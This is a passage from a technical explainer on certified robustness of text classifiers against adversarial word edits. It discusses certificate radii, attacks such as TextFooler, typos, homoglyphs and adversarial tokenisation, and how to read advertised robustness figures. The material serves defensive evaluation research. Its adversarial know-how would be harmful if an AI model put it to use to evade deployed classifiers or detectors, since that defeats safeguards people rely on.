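For reading comprehension, Welbl and colleagues added questions with randomly replaced names to the training data and labelled them unanswerable. This lowered the attack's success rate from 54.7% to 18.9%, and the gain in robustness extended to names not used in training. The share of exactly correct answers stayed at about 73% overall, but it fell from 70.1% to 66.1% on answerable questions and rose from 76.0% to 80.7% on unanswerable ones. Part of the gain in robustness therefore came from a greater tendency to report that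 there is no answer.

Both methods generate their pairs automatically. In 2020 Gardner and others proposed contrast sets, in which people make small edits to test examples, typically so that the correct label changes. Kaushik and others had people make similar edits to produce training data. A contrast set complements a certificate because it measures whether the model's prediction changes when it should.

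*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates based on distances between inputs as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses, and questions whether accuracy and certified robustness fundamentally conflict. This is compatible with Tramèr and colleagues' findings. If every allowed edit preserves the true label, a perfect classifier is both accurate and robust to all of them. The conflict arises when some allowed edits change the label.

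### Edits outside the set

An attacker does not have to use the defender's word lists. Dong and colleagues tested the interval-trained CNN and showed that accuracy can then fall below the certified figure. An attacker can also insert words or introduce typos.

In their CERT-ED paper, Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of an ordinary RoBERTa, RanMASK (which certifies only replacements) and CERT-ED on 1,000 texts under several kinds of edit. BAE-I inserts words, BERT-Attack replaces words with substitutes from BERT, and DeepWordBug introduces typos.

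| Data and classifier | Clean | BAE-I | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, ordinary | 94.5% | 58.5% | 29.0% | 22.1% | 43.5% |
| AG-News, RanMASK | 91.7% | 79.6% | 45.1% | 48.5% | 47.7% |
| AG-News, CERT-ED | 92.0% | 78.1% | 54.4% | 56.1% | 56.9% |
| Spam, ordinary | 97.6% | 94.8% | 54.6% | 36.2% | 80.2% |
| Spam, RanMASK | 97.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 93.9% | 92.1% |
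| Spam, CERT-ED | 97.2% | 94.9% | 94.7% | 95.5% | 94.3% |

On AG-News, typing errors cut RanMASK's accuracy almost in half. The certificate covers misspellings, since a misspelt word counts as a replaced word, but the attack may change more words than the radius allows. Insertions, which the certificate doesn't cover, did much less damage. They also did less damage to the ordinary classifier, so the insertion attack is probably weaker. CERT-ED's proof against insertions gave it no visible advantage against that attack. A certificate's guarantee holds only within its radius. Attacks measure how quickly accuracy falls beyond it, which depends heavily on the task.

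Paraphrases usually change far more words than any published radius allows. The most relevant measurements are of classifiers without certificates. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition to detect machine-written text, teams knew in advance how the organisers would alter the texts. They learned to handle most of the changes, but scored only 61.3% against synonym swaps, 60.6% against paraphrases and 49.2% against letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets. Converting lookalikes back to ordinary letters before classification would probably fix most of the last problem, but no step that simple undoes a paraphrase.

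### Texts that arrive already altered

Researchers compute certificates on original texts with known labels. A deployed classifier receives unlabeled texts that an attacker may already have changed. Cullen and colleagues stress that it can therefore certify a wrong prediction, so a certificate does not show that a text is unaltered. They also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where to search, and recommend showing them only to people with trusted access.

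The certificate can still show that an attack did not change the prediction. If it holds for three edits around the received text, and the attacker made at most three, then the original lies within the radius and has the same predicted label, though that label may be wrong.

This argument requires that every edit can be undone within the same set. Replacements up to a fixed number always meet this condition. Ye and colleagues assume that their synonym lists are symmetric, so if "amusing" may replace "funny", then "funny" may replace "amusing". Jia and colleagues' lists depend on context, so they may not be symmetric. Lists computed from the altered text could leave out the original word, and the certificate would then not cover the writer's original text.

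### Words, characters and tokens

The size of a radius depends on what counts as one edit. If text is split into words at spaces, a stray space that turns "film" into "fi lm" is one character edit but two word edits, a replacement and an insertion. Replacing a ten-letter word with an unrelated one is a single word edit but up to ten character edits. A radius of 3 words therefore can't be compared directly with a radius of 3 characters.

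Most current models read tokens rather than words or characters. This makes interval proofs harder, because they usually need one box per position, and if a substitute splits into three tokens where the original was one, every later token shifts. Welbl and colleagues name BERT's word fragments and its depth as the two main obstacles to extending their proof to it. Smoothing methods such as CERT-ED avoid the difficulty because they alter the words before the model splits them, so their proofs hold however the model does so.

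The same text can also be split into tokens in several valid ways. "Revolution" might be one token, or the four tokens "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". The standard procedure always picks the same split, so a model sees hardly any others in training. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a Llama model with about a billion parameters that correctly answered 94% of a set of questions about the letters in words. Splitting the same text at random lowered its accuracy by 29.8 percentage points, and using splits chosen by a search lowered it to 6.1%.

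Training on splits drawn uniformly at random raised accuracy under the search to 69.6% without reducing accuracy on standard splits. The questions were an especially hard test because they were about spelling. On six general question sets, random splits lowered the accuracy of a larger Llama model, given ten solved examples with standard splits, by only about two to seven points. An attacker also needs to submit tokens directly to choose the splits, which an ordinary text box doesn't allow. None of these tests involved a text classifier with a certificate.

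Steger and colleagues also derive a bound on how far $k$ token edits can move the output of a transformer with one layer:

$$\gamma = \sqrt{2}\,\|W\|\left(\frac{d}{d-1}\right)^2 C_1C_2\sqrt{k}.$$

Here $W$ is the embedding matrix, $d$ is the width of the vectors, and $C_1C_2$ is proportional to the Lipschitz constant of the attention block. Quadrupling the number of edits only doubles the bound. The formula has no term for how the model was trained, so random splits can tighten the bound only by making the weights or the constants smaller. The formula also does not apply to the Llama models in the experiments, which have many layers.

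### Which model has the guarantee

If a company certifies a smoothed vote but runs the network only once per text, the certificate doesn't cover its predictions. Voting can also make a large difference in practice: when attacked with TextFooler on AG-News, RanMASK's vote kept more than twice the accuracy of an ordinary RoBERTa. But with 1,000 copies per prediction, as in Huang and colleagues' certification tests, a service that handles a million texts a day would have to run its network a billion times a day.

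Even in research, the attacked classifier may differ from the certified one. Huang and colleagues used only 100 copies during attacks, to save time. Suppose there are only two classes and the correct one has a true vote share of 55%. A vote of 1,000 copies picks the wrong class less than once in a thousand tries, while a vote of 100 does so about 15% of the time. An attack that tries hundreds of versions has many chances to succeed through sampling error, so the measured accuracy under attack may be lower than the certified classifier's would have been.

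Cullen and colleagues want papers to report running time, memory use and how well the work divides among processors, because methods differ so much on all three. An existing competition compares interval-style methods on shared code and hardware, but it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz bounds. Cullen and colleagues also worry that the word "guarantee" leads users to neglect other precautions. They accept that a partial guarantee still improves security, but think a false sense of safety is more likely when reports leave out the guarantee's limits.

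### Reading a reported certificate

Suppose a company advertises a film-review classifier with "80% certified robustness, confirmed by 81% accuracy under attack". Its technical report, based on 500 test reviews of about 200 words each, contains the following details.

| Check | Entry in the report | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Set of edits | Any words may replace the originals | The proof leaves out insertions, deletions and most paraphrases |
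| Unit | Words separated by spaces | A stray space inside a word falls outside the set, because it adds a word |
| Radius | 3 | An attacker who changes more than 1.5% of the words faces no guarantee |
| Kind of proof | Statistical, with 99% confidence for each review | Up to 5 of the certificates may be false on average |
| Model | Vote over 1,000 masked copies | A single run of the network has no guarantee |
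| Clean accuracy | 90%, against 94% for the ordinary network | The vote gets 20 more reviews wrong before any attack |
| Certified share | 80% of the 450 reviews classified correctly | 360 reviews, or 72% of all 500 |
| Attack | 405 of all 500 reviews still correct after up to three replacements | Accuracy under attack is 81% |

The advertised figures look closer than they are because they have different denominators. Measured over all the reviews, certified accuracy is 72% and accuracy under attack is 81%, so robust accuracy lies between the two. Allowing for five false certificates reduces the lower bound to 71%. The range is meaningful only because the attack made the same kind of edits as the certificate covers, within the same radius and against the same vote. An attack allowed to change ten words could have reduced accuracy below 72% without contradicting the proof.

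These figures all assume that the correct label never changes, although the set lets an attacker replace "great" with "terrible". To test this assumption, the company could give people 100 of the certified reviews and ask them to reverse the sentiment by replacing at most three words. If they succeeded on 40, and the sample was typical, about 144 of the 360 certificates would guarantee a wrong answer on at least one text in the set. The certificates could then guarantee the right answer after every permitted edit for at most about 216 reviews, or 43% of the 500.
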